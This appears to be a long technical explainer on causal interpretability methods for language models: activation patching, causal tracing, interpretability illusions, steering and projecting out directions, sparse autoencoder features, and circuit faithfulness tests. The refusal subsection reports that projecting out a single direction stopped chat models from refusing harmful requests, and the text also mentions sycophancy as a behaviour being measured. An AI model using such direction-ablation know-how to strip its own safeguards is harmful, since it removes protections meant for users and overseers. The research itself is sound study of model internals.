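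Part of this is a ceiling effect. The average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which leaves very little variation between facts to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing problems, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and three other editing methods. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percent. Tracing did best when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noised subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

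So a strong tracing effect doesn't show that a layer is the best place to edit. Nor does a successful edit show where the model stored the fact. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If that is right, a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold the fact, not whether it did before the edit.

The claim that causal tracing tested directly still holds. At certain positions and layers, the clean activation carries enough information about the subject to restore the answer. Hase and colleagues also accept that ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens, which fits the tracing results.

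Researchers nevertheless kept using causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes ROME and its derivatives as relying on causal tracing to locate facts. Its own experiments applied causal tracing to 100 prompts in a two-layer model and then edited the first MLP layer, which had the higher score.

### The corrupted prompt and the metric

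Even the location that tracing finds depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighboring MLP layers at a time. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped the subject for another one, as in the Colosseum example, the peak almost disappeared. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

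Restoring several layers together also produces a more pronounced peak. With noise corruption, restoring three, five or ten MLP layers at once gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers separately. The layers may do something jointly that none of them does alone, or restoring them all may keep corrupted information from entering between them. Under either explanation, the effect can be attributed only to the group, since restoring single layers gave a weak peak.

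The results also depend on the metric. With swapped subjects, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise and logit difference, it was 0.77 times the effect at the middle tokens. The last token's special role is therefore much clearer with probability, the metric Meng and colleagues chose, than with logit difference.

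Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by swapping the subject's name rather than adding noise, because noise can break the mechanism under study. On clean IOI prompts, the Name Mover Heads give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise on the second "John", they split it between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads, which direct the Name Mover Heads' attention, recovered the whole logit difference when the corrupted prompt used a swapped name, but only half of it under noise.

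Swapping activations between two prompts can reveal only what differs between them, so the results depend on which words change. In IOI, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" revealed only one of the three Name Mover Heads, while changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every combination of corruption and metric. It is better to try several corruptions when resources allow.

Each metric can also mislead in its own way, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise comparing several:

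- Probability exaggerates effects near a threshold. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.
- Probability can hide harmful components. In the IOI runs with a swapped name, the right answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that, and Zhang and Nanda's search missed one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads.
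- Logit difference can reward damage. The corrupted run strongly favors "Paris", so a patch that merely scrambles the model will lower the logit of "Paris" and look like a partial recovery of "Rome". Checking the logit of "Rome" by itself exposes this.
- Accuracy gives all the credit to whichever component happens to push the answer over the line.

### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

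Researchers often want to restore only part of a layer's activations, such as a single direction. This can produce a new kind of false positive, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023) call an interpretability illusion.

Suppose a layer's activation has two coordinates, and is (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (−1, 0) on the corrupted one. No later layer uses the first coordinate. The second is 0 on all real prompts, but setting it to 1 would make the later layers produce the answer "Rome". In normal use, this layer contributes nothing to the answer, which reaches the output by another route.

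Now the researcher patches only the diagonal direction, the one that points equally along both coordinates. This splits each activation into a part along the diagonal and a part at right angles to it:

- clean: (1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5)
- corrupted: (−1, 0) = (−0.5, −0.5) + (−0.5, 0.5)

The patch takes the diagonal part from the clean run and keeps the other part from the corrupted run:

- patched: (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1)

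The second coordinate is now 1, which never happens on a real prompt, and the model outputs "Rome", so the direction passes the sufficiency test. But restoring the whole layer gives (1, 0) and has no effect, because the later layers don't use the only coordinate that changed. The sufficiency result is suspect because the direction passes the test while the layer containing it fails.

This can happen in real MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden values and maps them to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries the order of the two names in IOI. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output in the desired way when patched. They searched in two places at the last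 token: the hidden activations of MLP layer 8, which the original study had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream just after that layer. The patches came from prompts with the names in the other order, so a successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name.

| Patched part | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8, all of it | −8% | 0% |
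| MLP layer 8, the direction DAS found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, all of it | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, the direction DAS found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the Name Mover Heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP layer behaves like the diagonal in the example: patching it works much better than patching the whole layer, and removing a component that can't influence the output by itself eliminates most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in a version of the MLP layer with random weights and added only the resulting change to the real layer's output. This direction worked even better than the original. The effect evidently depends on the layer's position between the heads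 that send the signal and those that read it, not on anything the layer has learned.

The same pattern appeared in experiments that patched GPT-2 XL to change recalled facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. This could explain what Hase and colleagues found. A ROME edit is nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction of an MLP layer's activations, at least in layers 20 to 35 of that model. The edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, even if the layer did not store the fact.

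### Is it an illusion?

The defenders of DAS include several of its inventors. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the test, the evidence and the word "illusion".

Their technical argument uses a tiny network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Everyone agrees that the direction of the third value carries the signal. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of that direction that the output ignores, and patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output rose only to 1.8 instead of 5, so a plainly correct direction seems to fail the test.

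This result depends on scaling. Removing the ignored part leaves a vector shorter than 1, and patching a direction properly requires rescaling it to length 1. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the direction passes, so a footnote in the reply is wrong to claim that rescaling would make the problem worse. But only one direction in this network affects the output, so the supposedly illusory direction also passes after rescaling. The toy network is too small to show whether the test works in a layer with 768 outputs.

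Wu and colleagues regard changing 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that a model could lose half its logit difference by going from 50.5 to 50.25 percent confidence. That is true of a model that was undecided to begin with, but GPT-2 small starts the IOI task with a logit difference of about 3.3. Losing 46.7 percent of it means losing roughly 1.5, which is a lot for one direction in one layer. Their objection to the experiments on facts is much stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may do nothing more general than produce one particular answer. The IOI directions don't have this problem, because the test used new names and sentence templates.

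The two sides hardly differ on the main factual question. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, patching the residual stream changed 70 percent of answers and patching MLP layer 8 changed 4 percent, and they too concluded that the MLP layer carries almost no information about name order. But they reject the idea that a dormant pathway is an error. They consider it a fact about the network's geometry, and think a method that reveals it is working correctly. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this, since a different choice of axes in their toy network makes the "illusory" direction look like the real one.

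Which side is right depends on the claim. The pathway can be used to control the model, but it is not how the model normally solves the task. The experiment with random weights is hard to rebut on this second point, because a method that finds a "name order" direction in a layer of random numbers can't be relied on to show that a trained layer represents name order. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which every signal at a position has to pass through, and checking each direction by other means.

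### Harmless and harmful divergence

In the example, no real prompt produces the activation (0, 1). Grant and colleagues show that patched activations often diverge from natural ones in this way. They tested three popular methods, including a version of DAS, and each produced activations measurably further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

Divergence that later layers ignore does no harm. Their example of harmful divergence, which activates a hidden and normally inactive pathway, is a small network with three ReLU neurons that sorts activations into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation changes the answer to A, as intended. But for one of the two class B activations, the change comes entirely from the third neuron, which is inactive for every natural activation. Someone who looked only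 at the answers would think the patch had reproduced the normal mechanism.

A patched activation can also give the right answer in the experiment but a wrong one in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. The patched activation gives the right answer, A, when this number is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, the answer becomes C, which no natural activation would produce in that range. A researcher would have to test every context to rule out such errors.

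Whether a divergence does harm also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A change that cancels out before the output doesn't affect a claim about the model's answer, but may invalidate a claim about a layer in between. Grant and colleagues found no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless, so they try to reduce all of it. While DAS searches for a direction, they penalize patched activations for differing from the average of natural activations that should mean the same thing. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate. In an artificial task, directions trained with the penalty also worked better on classes not seen in training. The penalty lowers the risk of hidden pathways but can't rule them out.

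Restoring a whole component is safer than restoring a direction, because the inserted activation occurred on a real prompt. Combining a vector from the Colosseum run with activations from the Louvre run may still be new to the network. Swapping one landmark for another keeps this mismatch small, which is another reason to prefer it to noise.

### The claim that a restored answer supports

If the experiment at the beginning of this section gave the supposed result, the researcher could write, "On this pair of prompts, replacing the residual stream at the landmark's last token after this layer with its value from the Colosseum run recovers 87.5 percent of the logit difference between 'Rome' and 'Paris'." This would mean that the difference between the two vectors is enough to account for most of the change in the answer, provided that the rest of the model is processing "The … is in" and the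 later layers run normally.

The experiment changed only an activation, so it doesn't show that this layer's weights store the location of the Colosseum. It also doesn't show that the model needs this vector to answer "Rome", which a noising experiment would test.

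## Steering a direction and projecting it out

In steering, researchers construct a change to the model's activations, rather than inserting an activation computed on another prompt as in patching. They first look for a direction in activation space that represents a property, such as positive sentiment. A common method is to average the activations on examples with the property and subtract the average on examples without it.

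If h is an activation and v is a vector of length 1 along the chosen direction, the researcher can do two things:

- steer: replace h with h + αv
- project out: replace h with h − (h·v)v

Steering adds v to h, scaled by α, and tests sufficiency by checking whether the behavior appears. Projecting out removes the component of h along v, whose size is h·v, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. This tests necessity, because the researcher can check whether the behavior persists without that component.

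Steering with a negative coefficient doesn't by itself show that a direction v is necessary for a behavior. Subtracting a fixed amount of v can push an activation's component along v past zero and into the opposite range, so the model may stop one behavior because the intervention caused another. Projecting out v sets that component to exactly zero. As with zero ablation, zero isn't always a neutral value, so setting the component to its average may be safer.

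### A vector that steers but is not needed

A vector can pass the steering test just because it is correlated with the direction the model uses. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The model produces a behavior whenever the first is above 0. The second measures how formal the text is and doesn't affect the behavior. The activation is (3, 0) on a prompt that elicits the behavior and (−3, 0) on one that doesn't. The direction the model uses is therefore t = (1, 0).

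The researcher doesn't know this, and happens to collect examples in which the behavior goes together with formal writing. The average activation is (3, 4) on examples with the behavior and (−3, −4) on the others. The difference is (6, 8), and scaling it to length 1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). This vector separates the two groups of examples well, but most of it is formality. On the original two prompts, it gives these results:

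| Experiment | Start | Result | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer along v with a dose of 3.6 | (−3, 0) | (−0.84, 2.88) | absent |
| Steer along v with a dose of 10 | (−3, 0) | (3, 8) | present |
| Project out v | (3, 0) | (1.92, −1.44) | present |
| Project out t | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | absent |

The two prompts differ by 3.6 along v, so 3.6 is the natural amount to add, but adding it does not produce the behavior. Adding 10, nearly three times as much, does. Projecting out v leaves 64 percent of the signal in the first coordinate, and the behavior continues.

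In general, if c is the cosine of the angle between v and t (0.6 here), steering with dose α moves the first coordinate by αc. Any vector with a positive c therefore produces the behavior once the dose exceeds 3/c. Projecting out v removes a fraction c² of the signal. With c = 0.1, a dose of 31 would still produce the behavior, but projecting out v would remove only 1 percent of the signal.

### Why steering is weaker evidence than patching

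In a steering experiment, the researcher chooses the size of the change, whereas in a patching experiment it is set by the difference between two activations the model computed. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning between a strength too small to change the behavior and one large enough to degrade the model's performance. Someone who keeps raising the strength until the behavior appears has a good chance of succeeding even with a poor vector.

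Steering also produces activations that no prompt would. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove this for transformers with smooth activation functions. Their argument has three steps:

1. A model accepts a finite number of prompts up to its maximum length, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space.
2. The squared distance between a steered activation on one prompt and the natural activation on another is an analytic function of the model's weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point.
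3. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of probability zero. With randomly initialized weights, the chance of an exact match is therefore zero, and training preserves this.

The proof covers vectors made from class averages. Even a vector chosen to match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

The theorem rules out an exact match between a steered activation and a natural one, whether the dose is 0.001 or 1,000. It doesn't show how far the steered activation is from the nearest natural one, or whether the difference matters. The experiments are more informative. Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three language models, both by inverting the activations token by token and by adding many examples to the prompt. Neither method came close to a match. They conclude that successful steering doesn't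 show that a user could get the same behavior by writing the right prompt.

One problem with steering is that it moves activations in a straight line, while natural activations may lie along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along a curve fitted to the natural activations kept the model's predictions close to those it makes on real prompts, while straight-line steering took them far away.

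### Controls for a steering experiment

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) studied how single words affect whether a model refuses a request. They steered eight models along a direction associated with refusal, using several controls that would suit most steering experiments.

The dose is a multiple of the average shift that alarming words in a prompt cause along this direction, so a dose of 1 is a shift the model produces without steering. At a dose of 1.5, steering raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. A dose of 0.75 had a smaller effect.

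Random vectors of the same length raised refusal by at most 2 points, so adding just any vector of that length was not enough to raise it much. But random vectors may disturb the model less overall. Zhang and colleagues therefore scaled them up until they changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as the real direction did. This required 1.7 to 4.7 times the original length, and the random vectors still affected refusal less than the real direction in every model.

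Steering with random vectors can't expose a confound like the one in the toy example, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the typical cosine is about 0.04, far below the formality vector's 0.6. A stricter control is to steer with a direction for the suspected confound.

As with patching, both the average effect and the effect on each prompt matter. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites 2024 research in which a steering vector worked on some inputs but failed or had the opposite effect on others.

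### Sentiment: both tests succeed

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of test on sentiment. They used five methods to find a sentiment direction and got roughly the same direction each time, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. One method needed only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives.

To steer the model, Tigges and colleagues gave it the beginning of a glowing film review and subtracted increasing amounts of the sentiment direction from its activations. The continuations became steadily more negative but stayed coherent. The researchers were wary of pushing activations outside their normal range, but the smoothness of the change reassured them somewhat.

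They also patched along the direction, which avoids the problem of choosing a dose. If h′ is the activation on another prompt, directional patching replaces h with

- h + (h′·v − h·v)v

Patching along a direction is a form of steering in which the difference between two real prompts sets the size of the change. In Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, patching along the best direction in one layer reversed the model's classification of 53.5 percent of real film reviews, compared with 0.6 percent for a random direction.

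The necessity test used the larger Pythia-2.8B and reviews that it classified correctly. Projecting out the sentiment direction at every token and every layer cut the logit difference by 71 percent and reduced accuracy from 100 to 62 percent, where guessing would give about 50 percent. Projecting out random directions changed both measures by less than 1 percent. Most of the model's ability to do the task evidently depends on this direction. But the patching and projection figures come from different models, so they don't show that the same vector passes both tests.

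Projection can also show where a model stores information. Projecting out the sentiment direction only at commas, which have no sentiment of their own, lowered accuracy by 18 points. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered it by 19 points, so nearly everything the commas contributed to this task lay along that direction.

### Truth: a correlated direction steers almost as well

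Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that represents whether a statement is true. They found directions using simple statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would give the same probe output as the average activation for true ones.

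The table shows how much steering changed LLaMA-2-13B's answers. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means the model labeled false statements true with the same confidence it normally has for true statements, or the reverse.

| Examples used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | class averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
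| City statements and their negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | class averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The first two rows show that detecting and steering are different tests. Probes trained with logistic regression, a standard method, classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as the class-average probes did, but were much worse as steering vectors.

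Marks and Tegmark explain this with a second feature that isn't at right angles to truth. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0), and another feature lies along (0.6, 0.8) and varies widely whether or not the statement is true. The class averages still differ along (1, 0), because the other feature averages out. But a classifier is most accurate when it ignores that feature, so logistic regression gives a direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6). This direction separates the classes well, even though truth varies along (1, 0).

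The third row is a real counterpart of the formality example. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a very likely or a fairly unlikely word. The probe did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some sets of statements. It still steered false statements toward "true" with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.85 for the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this worked because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements (0.95).

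They added and subtracted these directions but did not project them out. Their results therefore show that the truth direction is enough to change the model's answers, and that it does so better than a likelihood direction, but not that the model needs it.

### Refusal: one direction, or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported the best-known result of this kind. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, one direction passed both tests. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

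Later studies have complicated this picture, mostly through the necessity test. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derived separate directions from 11 sets of prompts. The directions differed geometrically, but steering with any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Projecting them out gave more varied results, although projecting out a direction derived from all 11 sets together suppressed refusal broadly. These results would be expected if the directions share a component, since steering with any vector that contains enough of it would increase refusal.

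According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), research from 2025 found families of directions that can control refusal. Another study from that year separated a direction for refusing from a direction for recognizing harmful requests. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still represent a request as harmful.

The result also transfers poorly to some newer models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that projecting out a direction made four reasoning models comply with more harmful requests, but that refusal was harder to separate from their general abilities. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested three estimates of the direction in one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B. Projecting out the first removed 4 percent of refusals, and projecting out the second removed none. Projecting out the third removed 88 percent, but only because the model's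 output became incoherent.

The two studies seem to disagree about GPT-OSS-20B, possibly because the later one counted only coherent answers and used a wide range of requests. A researcher who counted refusals without reading the outputs would have reported the 88 percent as a success.

### Detect, steer and silence

Researchers can use a direction to detect a behavior, steer it, or suppress it by projecting the direction out. In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher compared these uses for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B. For each combination of model and behavior, the researcher found one direction from class averages and another by logistic regression.

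According to the post, every direction detected the behavior on new examples with an AUC of at least 0.91 and steered it more strongly at higher doses. Silencing was much less reliable. Each method's direction clearly silenced the behavior in two of the four combinations of behavior and model, but only one combination was the same for both methods. For sycophancy in Llama-3, the class-average direction worked and the logistic regression direction had no effect. For refusal in Gemma-2, the reverse was true.

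One of the failures is less surprising than the post implies, because the direction involved also failed to detect the behavior. The post lists an AUC of 0.49 for the class-average direction in Mistral-7B, which is no better than guessing and contradicts the claim that every direction detected the behavior.

The proposed explanation is a confound in the class averages, as in the toy example. If examples with the behavior also tend to be longer or more formal, the difference between the averages includes length or formality, and projecting out that difference removes mostly the confound. Marks and Tegmark describe the opposite situation, in which the other feature is unrelated to the label and class averages do better than logistic regression, so neither method is always safer.

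The researcher tested the explanation by correcting the class averages for the main way in which examples vary within each class. The corrected and original directions were nearly the same in Llama-3, with cosines of at least 0.92, but the cosine was 0.54 in Gemma-2 and 0.12 in Mistral-7B. In Gemma-2, projecting out the original direction raised refusal by 3 percentage points, while projecting out the corrected one lowered it by 17. This supports the explanation, at least for Gemma-2.

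But a confound alone doesn't guarantee that silencing will fail. In the toy example, projecting v out of the average activation of the formal examples, (3, 4), gives (0, 0), which removes the behavior. The behavior survives only on prompts where it doesn't go together with formality, so the explanation holds only if the confound is weaker in the test than in the examples used to find the direction.

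The post's resulting rule is to use the original direction if its cosine with the corrected one is at least 0.80, and the corrected one otherwise, then run the silencing test. In 17 of 22 test cases, the chosen direction silenced the behavior. In the other five it didn't, and the rule raised an alarm. The researcher chose the 0.80 cutoff using the same 22 cases, so this isn't an independent test, though any cutoff in the gap between the low and high cosines would have led to the same choices. An alarm shows only that the chosen direction failed, which doesn't establish the post's claim that no direction at that layer would have worked.

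This study is too small to show how often silencing fails, but other research supports the general warning about detection. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that removing explicit textual clues lowered the AUC of probes for sycophancy and other behaviors by 8 to 38 points. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing telltale words lowered the AUC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than guessing.

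### Does only silencing prove a causal role?

The forum post is partly right that silencing is the only one of the three methods that proves a causal role. Detection involves no intervention, and strong steering can succeed with almost any correlated vector, so these two alone don't show that the model uses the direction.

But a direction can fail the silencing test and still have a causal role. Suppose the toy model works like the OR circuit, so that the behavior appears when either coordinate is above 0. Projecting (1, 0) out of the activation (3, 3) leaves (0, 3), and the behavior continues. Steering (−3, −3) along (1, 0) with a natural dose of 6 gives (3, −3), which produces the behavior. Self-repair by later layers can hide a direction's role in the same way, as the post acknowledges.

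A merely correlated vector can also pass the removal test. In the original toy model, projecting out the formality vector v lowered the first coordinate from 3 to 1.92. A behavior that required a value above 2 would have disappeared, even though v is mostly formality. Removal can also damage the model in general, as it did in GPT-OSS-20B. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* described how methods that remove whatever a probe finds can leave part of the concept behind and, in the worst case, destroy all the features the task needs.

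Steering along a direction, by an amount within the activations' normal range, shows that the output responds to movement along it. Projecting the direction out shows that the output depended on the activation's component along it. Both findings are causal, but neither shows that the vector is the model's own direction for the behavior. Joshi and colleagues raise the same objection to calling a patched set of components "the mechanism".

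The post's practical advice is still good. Adding the silencing test to the usual two tests takes little extra work, and it would have revealed flaws in several directions that otherwise looked sound.

### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

Researchers can also obtain directions without labeled examples by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of vectors:

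- â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here â is the reconstruction, b is a constant vector, and each feature has a direction d and a strength f, which is zero for most features on any given token. Another language model usually labels the features based on the texts that activate them. The labels therefore come only from detection, and researchers often check them by steering.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, steered features from public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 32,000 features per layer. They multiplied a feature's strength by 1 + k, where k is the steering coefficient. This worked in simple cases. For example, with a coefficient of 2 on a coffee feature, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

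Other features were harder to control. With a coefficient of 1, a feature labeled as tennis changed the model's stated favorite sport from baseball to soccer. A coefficient of 2 produced tennis, but the output soon turned to other sports. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect.

Steering sometimes showed that a feature's label was wrong. One feature labeled "references to coffee" also responded to the word "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues steered it strongly downward on a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket" instead. The feature apparently represents the letters "coff" rather than the drink. Two other features with the same label behaved differently.

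As Ronge and colleagues define the coefficient, a value of −1 would remove a feature. Their experiments with negative coefficients used values such as −2, −10 and −20, which reverse the feature, so these too are steering experiments and not necessity tests. Their selected examples show that features can be unreliable, but not how often they are.

### Are the reconstructions necessary and sufficient?

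Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested whether SAEs capture what GPT-2 small needs for the IOI task. They intervened on whole groups of attention heads that do the same job, such as the Name Mover Heads and their backups.

To test sufficiency, they replaced each activation a with its reconstruction â:

- sufficiency score = average logit difference with reconstructions / normal average logit difference

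A score of 1 means that the reconstructions do the task as well as the real activations.

To test necessity, they removed the reconstruction and kept only the part that the SAE had failed to capture, a − â, added to the average activation. If the SAE captured everything relevant, this should do as much damage as mean ablation:

- necessity score = 1 − |D(removed) − D(mean)| / |D(normal) − D(mean)|

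D is the average logit difference under each condition. If D is 3.3 normally, 0.3 under mean ablation and 0.9 with the reconstruction removed, the score is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8, because the leftover part still supports a fifth of the performance that mean ablation removes.

SAEs trained on IOI sentences did well on both tests, but SAEs trained on general web text, the usual training data, did not. Makelov and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the training data, since IOI sentences match the task much better.

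These two tests are less independent than noising and denoising. If â is almost identical to a, replacing a with â changes almost nothing and the leftover part is close to zero, so the SAE passes both. The scores also apply to the reconstruction as a whole, so a dictionary of meaningless features would score perfectly if it reconstructed every activation exactly.

Makelov and colleagues also tested whether individual features can control the model. They tried to change one fact about a sentence, such as which name is the answer, by removing one feature and adding another. They checked whether the model predicted the same next word as it did with the activation from a sentence where that fact actually differed. The standard SAEs trained on IOI had passed the tests of necessity and sufficiency, but they did markedly worse on this test than features built by hand from known facts about each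 sentence. Two newer designs came close to the hand-built features.

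## Testing a whole circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

When researchers propose a circuit, they claim that a set of components carries out a behavior and that the rest of the model contributes little to it. Testing the components one at a time can't settle this, because backup components and interactions distort the individual results. Researchers therefore intervene on the whole circuit at once, or on everything outside it (its complement).

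### Four experiments on one circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list four such experiments:

| Prompt | Intervention | Result if the circuit is right | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | the behavior disappears | Does the model need the circuit? |
| Clean | Ablate the complement | the behavior survives | Is the circuit enough on its own? |
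| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | the behavior appears | Are the circuit's clean activations enough? |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement | the behavior stays absent | Does the rest of the model fail without the circuit? |

If a researcher proposes component A as the whole circuit when the model computes A OR B, A passes both sufficiency tests and fails both necessity tests. If the model computes A AND B, the results are reversed.

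The two sufficiency tests can also disagree. In the "Nobel Peace" example, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects what the attention head did. But ablating everything except the neuron removes the behavior, because the neuron then computes its activation from corrupted inputs. Miller and colleagues point out that a restored component also sends its clean signal through connections that aren't in the circuit. Ablating every connection outside the circuit prevents both problems.

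The test that restores the complement is hard to pass for a similar reason. If the researcher has left out any component that comes after the circuit, that component's saved activation may already contain the answer. Miller and colleagues summarize seven earlier studies, of which four ablated the complement and three restored the circuit. Their summary lists none that used either necessity test.

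A circuit can pass all four tests and still omit a component. Suppose a behavior requires a signal S and at least one of two components, N and its backup B, so the output is S AND (N OR B). A researcher proposes S and N as the circuit. Ablating both stops the behavior because S is gone, and ablating B changes nothing. On the corrupted prompt, restoring S and N produces the behavior, and restoring B doesn't, because S is still missing. To find B, the researcher has to ablate N while leaving S in place.

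### The three criteria

In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed criteria that include ablations of this kind. They wrote M for the full model, C for the circuit, and F for the average logit difference on IOI sentences. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of each attention head outside it with that head's average output over three-name sentences. C \ K is the circuit with a set of components K also ablated, and M \ K is the full model with K ablated.

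- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|, the incompleteness score, should be small for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| should be large for at least one K that doesn't contain v.

(One formula for minimality in the text of the 2022 paper has a misprint. The version here matches the plot of the results.)

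In the example with S, N and B, let K be N alone. Removing K leaves the circuit with only S, so it can't produce the behavior, but the full model can because it still has S and B. The incompleteness score is 1, its maximum, which shows that the circuit is missing a component.

Wang and colleagues' own example is a model with two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR. Each chain works only if all its components do. The table adds a third candidate circuit, which includes a component that affects nothing. F is 1 when the behavior is present and 0 when it is absent.

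| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Highest incompleteness score | Lowest minimality score of any component, with the best K |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C₁ and C₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C₁, C₂ and the idle component | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three are perfectly faithful. C₁ alone is incomplete because, when K is C₁, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still has C₂ and performs the task.

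C₁ and C₂ together are complete, but showing that they are minimal requires choosing the right K. If K is empty, removing a component from C₁ has no effect, because C₂ still works. If K is C₂, only C₁ remains, and removing any of its components breaks it. The idle component scores 0 for every K. Without the minimality test, the entire model would pass, because it is always faithful and complete.

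### How the IOI circuit scored

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit recovered 87 percent of the full model's average logit difference, falling 0.46 short of 3.56. Because the MLP layers kept running, the result shows only that these heads are sufficient together with those layers.

Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues first tried ten random subsets and then each functional group, such as the Name Mover Heads. The circuit and the model stayed close in every case. They then built subsets with a greedy search, which repeatedly drew ten random heads from the circuit and added the most promising one to K. This produced incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. (It is a coincidence that this matches the faithfulness figure.)

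In the hardest test, the circuit failed to match the model when the same heads were removed from both. The most likely reason is that heads outside the circuit can perform part of the task, but the search didn't identify them. One subset from the search contains two Name Mover Heads, two induction heads and a Previous Token Head. Ablating this subset damages several stages of the mechanism at once, so the failure doesn't show what the circuit is missing.

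The search may also have underestimated the circuit's incompleteness. In the text, Wang and colleagues say they chose heads to maximize incompleteness, but the printed algorithm chooses the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, without running the full model. Either version is a greedy search, which can find a bad subset but can't rule out a worse one.

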